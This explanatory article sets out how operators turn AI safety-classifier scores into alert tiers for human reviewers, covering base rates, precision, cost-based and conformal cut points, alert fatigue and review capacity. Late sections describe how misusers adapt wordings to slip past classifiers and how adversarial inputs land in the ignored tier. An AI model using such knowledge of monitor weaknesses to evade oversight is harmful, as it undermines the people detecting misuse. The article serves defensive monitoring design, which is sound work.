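# Turning Safety Classifier Scores into Alert Tiers for Human Reviewers

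## Scores, cut points, tiers and reviewers

Companies that run chatbots, image generators and social platforms use software to look for misuse because their traffic is too large for people to read. A safety classifier is a model that takes a prompt, a response, an image or a whole conversation and gives it a score for likely misuse, usually a number between 0 and 1. Engineers often call a classifier that runs on a language model a guard model. Staff can examine only a small share of what the classifier scores, so the operator has to decide which items reach them and how fast. It does this by choosing cut points, or thresholds, which are the scores at which the handling of an item changes. The choice depends partly on how rare the harm is, because a cut point that yields a useful queue for a common harm can yield a nearly useless one for a rare harm. It also depends on the reviewers, whose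 attention changes with what they have already seen in the queue.

### From score to tier

OpenAI's *Moderation* is the guide to a free moderation service for developers. For each text or image, the model returns one overall flag, a yes or no for each of thirteen categories of harm, and a score for each category. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, with every other category close to zero, and the model flags only the violence category. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block, presumably because most services would not object to such a frame. The guide also warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as OpenAI updates the model. A score of 0.86 means an 86% chance only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match observed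 frequencies, and developers cannot tell this from the score alone.

Even when a classifier's scores are good, a badly placed cut point can miss harmful items. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial text-safety service on synthetic messages about fraud, bullying and gambling. The service's risk score ranked every harmful English gambling message above every harmless one, so a cut point could have separated the two groups perfectly. The service's own rule for recommending action still missed 14.4% of the harmful messages. Using one cut point for all categories is also a poor idea, because classifiers detect some harms better than others. In OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), a summary measure of accuracy across all cut points, where 1 is perfect, ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content.

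An alert tier is a band of scores between two cut points, together with a fixed action, an owner and a response time. The action is what happens to the item or the account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists several that its classifiers help trigger: adding instructions that steer the model's answer, stopping the answer, warning the user, and in severe cases closing the account. The owner is the person or team who must deal with the alert, and the response time is how long they have. A simple scheme might log everything in the lowest band, send the next band to general reviewers within a day, and page a specialist within the hour for the top band. Unless each band has an owner and a response time, nobody can tell whether the operator has enough staff to handle it.

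### Probability, severity and urgency

Operators are tempted to read three things into a single score: the probability that the flag is right, the severity of the harm if it is, and the urgency, or how much time is left for a response to help. These do not always go together. A conversation can be almost certainly abusive but do little damage. A vague question about growing a pathogen is probably innocent, but the harm could be terrible if it is not. Someone describing an assault that happened years ago may be describing grave harm that no reviewer can now prevent.

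Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences, one in which a robot punches the speaker and one in which it slashes the speaker up. The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, though a reader may consider the second more severe, and the filter described there blocks on probability alone. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* covers a version that scores each response for both probability and severity in each category, and divides each score into four levels from negligible to high. In one sample output, a response has a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity score of 0.43. The API uses both scores by default, while the web console offers only probability, so two customers who both block only "high" content can get different results.

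Public-warning agencies have long separated these quantities. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), a standard format for emergency messages such as storm warnings, has separate fields for urgency (how long people have to prepare), severity (how much harm the event would do) and certainty (how sure the sender is that it is happening or will happen). "Likely" in the certainty field means a probability above roughly 50%, regardless of the storm's severity. An agency can therefore issue an alert that marks an event as extreme in severity but only possible in certainty.

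Safety teams that keep only one score have to use it for all of these purposes. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that some content that should have been blocked wasn't, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and that the company is tuning its thresholds in response. Lowering a threshold catches additional severe cases, but it also catches mild cases with the same scores, and reviewers have to read those too.

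### A running example

Four rates describe what a cut point does. Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, whether flagged or not. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it is the rate a reviewer experiences, since reviewers mostly see flagged items. The other three determine it:

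precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, so the base rate is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. Its reviewers can read 1,000 conversations a day properly, which is its review capacity. The base rate is invented but not outlandish. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. These are signs of distress, not misuse, and the company calls the estimates provisional, but they give an idea of the scale.

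Suppose the operator is weighing three cut points for the service's classifier.

| Cut point | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Total flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| Middle | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 1,070 | 6.5% |
| Strict | 40% | 0.01% | 40 | 100 | 140 | 29% |

The loose cut point flags the most harmful conversations, but the reviewers can read only about a tenth of its flags. If they pick at random, they will find about 9 harmful conversations a day; they will do better if they start with the highest scores. With the middle cut point, they can read nearly everything flagged and will find about 65. With the strict one, they could read 860 more conversations than it flags, while 60 harmful conversations go unflagged. Even random picking from the loose queue is a large improvement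 on having no classifier, since 1,000 conversations drawn at random from the whole day's traffic would contain a harmful one about once every ten days.

Precision also varies a good deal among the conversations above a cut point. If the operator uses all three cut points to make tiers, the band between middle and strict holds 930 conversations, 30 of them harmful, a precision of 3.2%. The band between loose and middle holds about 9,000, of which 20 are harmful, or 0.2%. A reviewer assigned to that lowest band would read about 450 conversations for each harmful one. The 6.5% in the table reflects what reviewers see only if the same people read everything above the middle cut point.

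### Why most alerts about rare harm are false

More than nine in ten flags at the middle cut point are wrong, even though its false-positive rate is only 0.1%, because that rate applies to 999,900 harmless conversations while recall applies to 100 harmful ones. Before the classifier runs, the odds that a conversation is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, which is 90 at the loose cut point, 700 at the middle one and 4,000 at the strict one. A factor of 4,000 is strong evidence by ordinary standards, but it raises the odds only to about 2 to 5. For a flag to be right half the time, the factor would have to be about 10,000.

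Axelsson made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. People who ignore how rare the disease is guess far higher, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. A detector that caught every intrusion could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. If it caught 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms would fall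 only to 58%.

When harm is rare, precision depends heavily on the false-positive rate and very little on recall. In the running example, raising recall at the loose cut point from 90% to 100% would lift precision from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value, with recall unchanged, would lift precision to 8.3%. Recall still matters because it determines how many harmful conversations go unseen. In *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides on Axelsson's paper, Beznosov (2012) passes on the rule that false alarms should be judged against the number of intrusions one expects to detect. By that measure, the loose cut point produces 111 false flags for each true one, the middle cut point 14 and the strict cut point 2.5.

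Ordinary test sets hide the problem because they contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones. In Tuzhykov's test on English messages about social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), the service had 92.5% recall, a 4.3% false-positive rate and 95.7% precision (the share of its flags that were right). If only 1% of messages were harmful, Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound for precision is 8.3%. At the running example's base rate, the measured recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.2%. Precision on live traffic could be much higher, because the harmless messages in this test were deliberately hard, many of them close copies of harmful ones, and the service flagged none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages.

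Small tests cannot measure a low false-positive rate precisely. The service flagged none of just over a hundred harmless English messages for payment fraud, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate reaches up to 3.2%. At a million conversations a day, that interval covers anything from no false flags to about 32,000 a day. Distinguishing a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01% takes tens of thousands of harmless items, which in practice means using the operator's own traffic.

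Real reviews of rare harm look much like the calculation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one case. Anthropic later ran a model over the affected chats to look for harmful biological content, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Many of the flagged transcripts probably did contain harmful biological content but were written without harmful intent, so the precision of such a search depends on whether the operator is counting harmful content or harmful intent.

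Detectors can still be precise for rare kinds of misuse that leave distinctive traces. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) checked a sample of the flags that simple word lists had raised on users' messages to AI systems. Only 1.3% of the sampled flags for hateful messages were correct, compared with 82.4% for jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade a model to ignore its safety rules. The hate list matched only 0.010% of messages. A language model did the checking, and word lists are cruder than trained classifiers, but the gap is wide enough to show why one precision target for all categories makes little sense.

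### What false alerts do to the people who read them

Axelsson believed that security officers would learn to ignore all alarms if only a small share were real, even when there were few enough to investigate every one. He had no experiments on security staff, and relied on research from power stations, paper mills and ships, where operators seemed to lose faith in alarms well before half of them were false. If he was right, the strict cut point's 140 flags a day could still be a problem because 100 of them are false, even though reviewers could easily check them all.

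This decline is usually called alert fatigue. People respond less, or less carefully, when they receive many alerts that are mostly false or unimportant. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines it by three quantities: the share of alerts on which analysts reach no decision, the share of benign alerts they wrongly call malicious, and the fall in their accuracy over a shift. Under this definition, fatigue sets in when any of these exceeds what the site can tolerate. The second quantity doesn't quite fit the everyday meaning, because a reviewer who has stopped believing the alerts should be more likely to wrongly dismiss one than to wrongly confirm one.

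Wrongly confirming an alert is more typical of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, including the absence of a flag, instead of checking the evidence. For example, a reviewer might suspend a harmless user because the score was 0.97, or never open a conversation because the classifier did not flag it. Automation bias involves too much trust in the classifier, whereas alert fatigue leads to too little, so a remedy for one can worsen the other. Moving from the loose cut point to the strict one makes flags correct far more often, which gives reviewers better reason to take each flag seriously but also to stop checking, even though the classifier misses 60 harmful conversations a day at the strict cut point.

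The absence of a flag is especially hard to judge from experience. Under the strict cut point, an unflagged conversation has a 0.006% chance of being harmful, compared with 0.01% for a conversation picked at random. A reviewer who assumes that unflagged conversations are harmless will almost never be wrong, but because harm is rare, this is little evidence that the classifier is good at finding it. To measure how well the classifier finds harm, an operator needs people to review an audit sample drawn at random from both flagged and unflagged conversations.

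### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A team can use decision theory to calculate the best cut point from how serious each type of error is and how many hours are available for review. Decision theory doesn't determine how serious the errors are, and the cut point is only as good as the probabilities used to calculate it. Benchmark tests can show whether a classifier's scores match observed frequencies on labelled data, but that data may differ from live traffic in difficulty and almost always differs in base rate.

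Laboratory experiments give the clearest evidence of what causes reviewers to behave as they do, because the experimenter sets the share of false alerts and measures the effect. But the participants are often volunteers working for about an hour, and their targets appear much more often than once in 10,000. Hospitals have decades of records of professionals responding to drug warnings and bedside alarms when lives are at stake. These records count how often staff override alerts, but the counts alone don't distinguish careless overrides from correct ones. Treating a patient in the room is also a different job from moderating a queue.

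Security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks for attacks, are closer to the case of AI misuse because they also face adversaries who are trying not to be noticed. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large site where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. They also grade the 87 core studies in their survey by setting. Only a small subset reach the top grade, which is for work in live operations. Public benchmarks and simulations rank below that, and small synthetic or unevaluated proposals rank lowest. Interviews with analysts describe how people cope with their queues but don't measure how much harm goes undetected. Figures from platforms and AI companies cover the systems in question at full scale, but each company chooses what to count and publish, and outsiders can seldom check the labels behind a reported precision.

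## Theory: setting cut points from the costs of errors

Once an operator has decided how bad each kind of error is, it can calculate where a cut point should go. The simplest case has two actions, flagging a conversation and leaving it alone. Let p be the probability that the conversation is harmful, C_FP the cost of flagging a harmless one (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of leaving a harmful one alone (a false negative). Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging is a mistake only if the conversation is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of leaving it alone is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

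p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false flag, the cut point is 1/11, or 9.1%, and most conversations just above it will be harmless. The loss from each error can be measured in dollars, hours or any other unit, because only the ratio of the two losses matters.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) also allows for correct decisions that have their own costs or benefits. C_FP is then how much worse it is to flag a harmless item than to leave it alone, and C_FN is how much worse it is to leave a harmful item alone than to flag it. Elkan warns that it is easy to measure these costs from inconsistent baselines. For example, the cost table for a well-known German loan dataset assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults and 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid. Refusing a loan leaves the bank's money unchanged in either case, so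 the 1 is forgone profit. Recording it as a cost misstates the bank's returns but leaves the cut point for refusal at a 1/6 chance of default. If the bank counted the same profit twice, as a cost of refusing and as a gain from lending, the cut point would rise to 2/7. A safety team would make the same double-counting mistake if it treated a user's goodwill as both a cost of flagging a harmless item and a benefit of leaving it alone.

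Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tried the rule on a public set of labelled network traffic. They weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm and compared the resulting cut point of 9.1% with the usual default of 50%. With one of their two classifiers, misses fell from 27,400 to 77, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the rule because they scored the results with the same ten-to-one ratio and recalibrated the probabilities only for the low cut point. Their analysts were also simulated, so no person reviewed the false alarms.

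### The rule as a likelihood ratio

Signal detection theory, which studies how an observer tells a signal from noise, has the same rule in another form. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of someone who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to drive or cycle to work. Driving on a dry day is a false alarm and cycling in the rain is a miss. The look of the sky plays the part of the classifier's score, and the question is how much more typical that sky is of wet days than of dry ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after seeing a score are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio, so the operator should flag when

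(frequency of this score among harmful items) ÷ (frequency among harmless items) > [(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] × (C_FP ÷ C_FN)

If the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and misses are ten times as bad as false flags, a score must be about 1,000 times as frequent among harmful conversations as among harmless ones to justify a flag. If harm were ten times as common, the required ratio would be about 100. The cut point stays at a 9.1% probability of harm in both cases. The required ratio applies to a score exactly at the cut point, and scores above it are, on average, stronger evidence of harm.

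Developers often train classifiers on data with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, and the scores then reflect that mixture. Elkan shows how to adjust a score to the real base rate by converting it to odds, multiplying by the real odds of harm, and dividing by the odds of harm in the training data. For example, a score of 0.95 from a balanced training set means odds of 19 to 1, which become a probability of about 0.19% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The adjustment assumes that only the base rate has changed, so that harmful and harmless items each look the way they did in training. It also assumes that the score was a true probability on the training mixture, which many scores are not.

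### Three actions: ignore, review or block

Most operators can also ask a person to decide. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when an automatic recognition system should abstain. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule that the system should abstain whenever its best guess has a higher expected cost than abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If every error costs 1 and abstaining costs c, the system should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answer no when it is below c, and abstain in between. With c = 0.2, it hands a person every case between 20% and 80%. Abstaining is never worthwhile if c exceeds 0.5, because the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time.

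In misuse detection, missing a harm and blocking a harmless conversation are rarely equally bad, and human reviewers make mistakes too. *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets* (Liu, Yao and Li, 2011) gives general formulas for two cut points that allow a different cost for each action in each state of the world. Its example is an oil company that can drill, walk away or investigate further. For misuse, let r be the cost of a review, M the cost of a missed harm, q the share of harmful conversations that reviewers catch when they see them, and B the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless conversation.

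| Action | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | M | pM |
| Review | r | r + (1 − q)M | r + p(1 − q)M |
| Block at once | B | 0 | (1 − p)B |

Review costs less than ignoring when r + p(1 − q)M < pM, which simplifies to

p > r ÷ (qM)

Blocking costs less than review when (1 − p)B < r + p(1 − q)M, which simplifies to

p > (B − r) ÷ [B + (1 − q)M]

The table assumes that reviewers never wrongly block a harmless conversation, that a block prevents all of the harm, and that a reviewer who spots harm does so in time.

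If a review costs r = 5, a missed harmful conversation costs M = 5,000, reviewers catch a fraction q = 0.9 of harmful conversations, and blocking a harmless one costs B = 500, then review has a lower expected cost than ignoring when the probability of harm is above 5 ÷ 4,500, or about 0.11%. Blocking has a lower expected cost than review above 495 ÷ 1,000, or 49.5%. A conversation with a 10% chance of being harmful would cost 500 on average if ignored, 450 if blocked and 55 if reviewed. An operator with no reviewers would have a single cut point between ignoring and blocking at 500 ÷ 5,500, or 9.1%. With reviewers, review is the best option over a wide range on both sides of that point, and the range would disappear only if a review cost at least about 409.

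The next table varies the cost of a missed harm and the reviewers' catch rate.

| Cost of a missed harm (M) | Catch rate (q) | Review above | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 90% | 0.11% | 49.5% |
| 50,000 | 90% | 0.011% | 9.0% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 0.20% | 16.5% |
| 5,000 | 70% | 0.14% | 24.8% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.10% | 90% |

A tenfold change in M moves the lower cut point exactly tenfold. The catch rate has little effect on that cut point, because even a mediocre reviewer is worth using when a review costs 5 and a miss costs 5,000. It affects the upper cut point much more, because the main advantage of blocking over review is that a block doesn't depend on the reviewer noticing anything. The rule therefore has the uncomfortable implication that an operator whose reviewers get worse should block more content automatically.

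The assumption about wrongful blocks matters mostly at the lower cut point, where nearly all conversations are harmless. If reviewers wrongly block a share w of the harmless conversations they see, the lower cut point becomes (r + wB) ÷ (qM + wB). If w is 1%, the lower cut point doubles to 0.22%, while the upper one falls from 49.5% to 49.2%. Doctors face a similar choice between treating, not treating and ordering an imperfect test. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) review Pauker and Kassirer's formulas for this choice, which account for both false positives and false negatives. De Rooij and colleagues leave out the cost of the test, but note that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing even for a patient between the two thresholds.

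In the running example, the band between the loose and middle cut points has a precision of 0.2%, so it is worth reviewing on average, although precision at the lowest scores in that band may well fall below the 0.11% needed to justify review. The top band, at 29%, is not precise enough for automatic blocking. Following the rule would produce a queue of about 10,000 conversations for reviewers who can read 1,000, because the formula assigns each review a fixed cost of 5, regardless of how many there are.

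A deferred item can go through another automated check before a person sees it. Yao (2013), in *Granular Computing and Sequential Three-Way Decisions*, treats deferral as a step to a more detailed and more expensive examination, as when a doctor orders further tests. An operator might run a small classifier on everything and a larger model on the doubtful cases, then send reviewers the cases still in doubt. According to Yao, this saves money if the early stages decide most items. If most items reach the last stage anyway, it would be better to start there.

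### Severity and separate cut points

Since M appears in both formulas, two conversations with the same probability of harm can call for different actions. Suppose the first three rows of the table above describe three categories of misuse. A 20% chance of harm would lead to review in the two milder categories and an immediate block in the most severe one, so no single pair of cut points suits all three.

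Medical thresholds vary in the same way. de Rooij and colleagues report a South African study that inferred doctors' thresholds from their answers to hypothetical cases of possible tuberculosis in people with HIV. The doctors wanted about an 80% probability of tuberculosis before treating hospital patients in a stable condition, but only 3.4% for unstable patients. Thresholds also depend on how much harm unnecessary treatment would do. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria on modest suspicion because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. In the most severe category above, about ten of every eleven conversations blocked right at the 9.0% cut point would be harmless. If many of those come from scientists doing legitimate work, 500 is probably too low for B, and the cut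 point should rise.

Costs can also differ within a category. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a genuine one costs it $20, approving a genuine one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%.

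Reviewers with a single queue can handle such differences by ranking. The expected gain from reviewing a conversation is pqM − r. If the catch rate q and the review cost r are about the same for every item, the best order is by p × M, the probability of the harm times its cost. A 40% chance of a harm that costs 500 comes to 200, and a 1% chance of one that costs 50,000 comes to 500, so the less probable case should go first, though sorting by probability alone would put it last. Elkan's posting *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) describes work with Zadrozny on problems like this, where the system has to estimate both the cost and the probability for each new item. A separate severity score like Google Cloud's could be used to estimate M, but only after somebody decides how much worse a severity of 0.86 is than one of 0.43.

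Ranking by the product also makes errors in small probabilities matter more. If the true chance in the second case is 0.1% rather than 1%, the product falls to 50 and the order flips back. Such errors affect cut points too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates are wrong.

### Why the best F1 score answers a different question

Developers often choose the cut point that gives the highest F1 score on a test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + misses). *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if the scores are true probabilities, the cut point that maximises F1 is half of the best F1 the classifier can reach. This cut point can therefore never exceed 50%, and it depends on the other items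 in the batch. An item with a 10% probability of being harmful is flagged if it is the most suspicious in its batch. But if every other item in a large batch has a probability of 50%, the best F1 is close to 2/3, so the cut point is about 1/3 and the 10% item is not flagged. The paper also shows that if a classifier can't distinguish harmful items from harmless ones, flagging every item maximises expected F1.

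F1 doesn't take into account what a missed harm costs. In the running example, F1 is 1.8% at the loose cut point, 12% at the middle one and 33% at the strict one, so a developer who went by F1 would choose the strict one. Suppose the operator can pay for unlimited reviews at 5 each, reviewers catch 90% of the harms they see, and each missed harm costs 5,000. The total daily cost of reviews and missed harms is then about 145,000 at the loose cut point, 190,000 at the middle one and 321,000 at the strict one. The cut point with the best F1 therefore costs more than twice as much as the cheapest. If a missed harm costs only 500, the middle cut point is cheapest, but the strict one still has the highest F1.

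Another common choice is to maximise Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. This would favour the loose cut point here, but with no better justification. Maximising J is equivalent to treating a miss as (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate times as bad as a false flag, or 9,999 times in this example, whether or not anyone believes that figure. F1 and J can still be useful for comparing classifiers.

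### When a harm has no price

All of these calculations need a value for M, and for the worst harms any value looks arbitrary. Nobody can say with confidence how much reviewer time is equivalent to the harm from a conversation that helps someone release a pathogen, and a tenfold disagreement moves the lower cut point tenfold. Some costs also seem to differ in kind, such as exposing a private conversation to a stranger and missing a threat that may end in someone's death. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* points out that costs in decision theory can be medical, monetary, psychosocial or lost opportunities. The operator may therefore count more kinds of cost, but still has to put them all on one scale. Treating the harm as infinitely bad doesn't work either, because as M grows without limit, both cut points fall to zero and the operator blocks every conversation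 with any chance of being harmful.

An operator that sets no cost for a missed harm still acts as if it had set one. If it reviews only conversations above a 1% chance of harm, with r = 5 and q = 0.9, it behaves as though a missed harm cost about 556. Calculating these implied costs is a good way to find inconsistencies, such as a lower cost for weapons than for spam, but it doesn't show that the costs are right.

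Asking experts to name the cut point directly is unreliable, judging by the tuberculosis studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed. Doctors' intuitive thresholds for treatment were mostly between 20% and 50%, while thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and of the treatment were about 2% to 3%. The doctors' estimates of the individual risks were close to the published ones, so the gap arose from how they combined those estimates. They may have combined them badly, but they also seemed to think it worse to kill a patient by treating needlessly than to let one die untreated, which the calculation left out. In a Rwandan study of 28 health workers, including regret and financial cost raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%.

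The operator can put a range on M and see which decisions change. If M is anywhere from 500 to 50,000 and the other numbers stay the same, conversations with a probability between 1.1% and 9.0% always go to review, those below 0.011% are always ignored, and those above 90% are always blocked. The band between the middle and strict cut points has a precision of 3.2%, so review is a safe choice for it. The value of M does affect whether the band below it is ignored or reviewed, and whether the band above it is reviewed or blocked. Chowdhury and Tanvir did a simpler version of this check. They varied the cost of a miss from 5 to 20 times that of a false alarm, which corresponds to cut points from 16.7% to 4.8%, and the cost-based rule had the lowest cost throughout. A range is less helpful for catastrophic harms, because a realistic one may span too many orders of magnitude to settle any decision.

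**A limit on misses.** The statisticians Neyman and Pearson fixed a ceiling for one type of error and minimised the other. A safety team could decide that the classifier may miss at most 10% of harmful conversations in some category, then choose the cut point with the fewest false flags that meets this ceiling. The best rule is again a cut point on the likelihood ratio, but the ceiling determines it, so the team doesn't have to decide how many false flags a miss is worth. In the running example, a 10% ceiling selects the loose cut point. Compared with the middle one, it adds about 9,000 reviews a day and catches 18 more harmful conversations, which at 5 a review is about 2,500 per extra catch. Choosing the ceiling therefore still means accepting a price per catch, but the team can see that price before deciding whether the ceiling is sensible. The ceiling also covers only the classifier's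 misses. If reviewers catch 90% of the harmful conversations they see, the total missed rises from 10% to 19%.

Franc and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for abstaining classifiers. An operator can assign a cost to abstention, cap the average cost of the decisions the machine makes alone, or require the machine to decide some minimum share of cases. All three lead to the same form of rule, in which the machine abstains when the expected cost of deciding is above some level. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends the third option, which caps the share of abstentions, when the bottleneck is how fast people can process them. The second and third options remove the need to assign a cost to review, but the operator must still say how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful block.

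**Conformal risk control.** A ceiling is only useful if the operator can tell whether a cut point respects it, and a test set gives just an estimate. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a way to choose a cut point with a guarantee for a finite sample. To limit misses, the operator collects n conversations known to be harmful, none of them used to train the classifier. It then picks the highest cut point for which

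(number missed + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ the limit

With 500 examples and a limit of 5%, the cut point may miss at most 24 of them. The average miss rate on new conversations is then no more than 5%. *ReCIRC* (2026) quotes a result that, under mild conditions, this average is also at least 5% − 2/501, or about 4.6%, so the bound is fairly tight.

The guarantee holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over both the new conversation and the draw of the examples, so a particular team with its own 500 examples could easily have a true miss rate anywhere from about 3% to 7%. The average also covers all kinds of harm in the sample, so almost all cases of a rare and dangerous kind could go undetected while the total miss rate stays under 5%. Because of the +1 in the formula, a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 genuine examples.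 Operators are unlikely to have nearly that many for the catastrophic harms that motivated the objection.

The standard method also requires that lowering the cut point never increases the loss. Misses satisfy this but precision doesn't, because raising a cut point can lower precision. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to such quantities, and to several parameters at once, if the selection procedure is stable. This means roughly that its result doesn't depend much on any one example. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that the standard procedure still approximately works if the sample is large compared with the number of cut points tried. The amount by which the loss can exceed its target shrinks in proportion to √(log m ÷ n) for m cut points and n examples. With 100 cut points and 10,000 examples,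 that expression is about 0.02, which is too coarse for a review band whose precision is only 2% or 3%.

### What happens when users adapt

Each method assumes something different about future data. The cost-based rule assumes that the probabilities stay correct, so a change in the base rate makes its cut points wrong unless the operator applies Elkan's conversion. A ceiling on misses can still hold after the base rate changes, because it concerns only harmful conversations, but the scores of those conversations must keep the same distribution. Conformal risk control assumes that new harmful conversations are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) identifies this assumption as the method's limitation, because practical settings may violate it. A sensitivity range for M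 doesn't protect against any of these changes, because it varies the costs and not the probabilities.

People who misuse a service have a reason to break all of these assumptions. When a block stops one wording, they try another, and they keep the wordings that get through. Using a cut point therefore pushes the scores of harmful conversations down. Suppose an operator's cut point misses 5% of harmful conversations, and a fifth of misusers then find a style of request that the classifier misses half the time. The miss rate rises to 14%, but rerunning the calculation on the old examples would still give 5%. *Conformal Risk Control* includes extensions for shifting and adversarial data, but correcting for a shift requires some knowledge of the shift, which misusers won't provide.

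A cut point that catches every harmful example in testing may still miss others. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers for toxic text and set each one's cut point low enough to catch every harmful example in the evaluation set. They then drew boxes around the classifiers' internal representations of known toxic prompts and checked mathematically whether every point inside would score above the cut point. All three classifiers had some points that failed this check. Kezins and colleagues could not turn these points back into text, so some may correspond to no prompt that anyone could write.

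Adaptation is a particular problem for the review tier, because the three-action rule sends reviewers the conversations with middling probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where a model can't separate the classes, from novelty, where an input is unlike anything in its training data. It includes inputs built to mislead the classifier as a source of novelty. Such an input can get a confidently low score and land in the ignored tier, whatever the values of r, M, q and B. A separate detector for unusual inputs could send it to review, but the operator would need enough reviewer capacity for all the conversations it flags, and most unusual conversations are probably harmless.

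## Theory: limited review time, queues and the number of tiers

The three-action rule assumes that a reviewer is always available at a cost of 5, but reviewers in the running example can read only 1,000 conversations a day. That is too few to cover all three bands, although each band on average passes the rule's 0.11% test for review.

| Band | Conversations a day | Harmful | Band precision | Value of one review | Read each day |
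|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above strict | 140 | 40 | 29% | 1,286 | 140 |
| Middle to strict | 930 | 30 | 3.2% | 145 | 860 |
| Loose to middle | 9,019 | 20 | 0.22% | 10 | 0 |

The value of a review is the band's precision times the reviewers' 90% catch rate times the 5,000 cost of a missed harm. Reviewers who start with the top band and work down see about 68 of the 100 harmful conversations and recognise about 61. They leave unread 70 conversations in the middle band and the whole lowest band, where a review is still worth about twice its cost.

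### What one more review is worth

If the team could do one more review, it would choose a conversation from the middle band, where a review is worth about 145. A manager can compare that figure with the cost of hiring. If ten people do the 1,000 reviews by reading 100 conversations each a day, an eleventh would read the 70 conversations left in the middle band and 30 from the lowest. Those 100 reviews would be worth about 10,500 a day. A twelfth person would read only the lowest band, for about 1,000 a day. Both are worth hiring if a reviewer costs 500 a day, but only the eleventh is worth hiring if training, management and counselling bring the real cost to 2,000.

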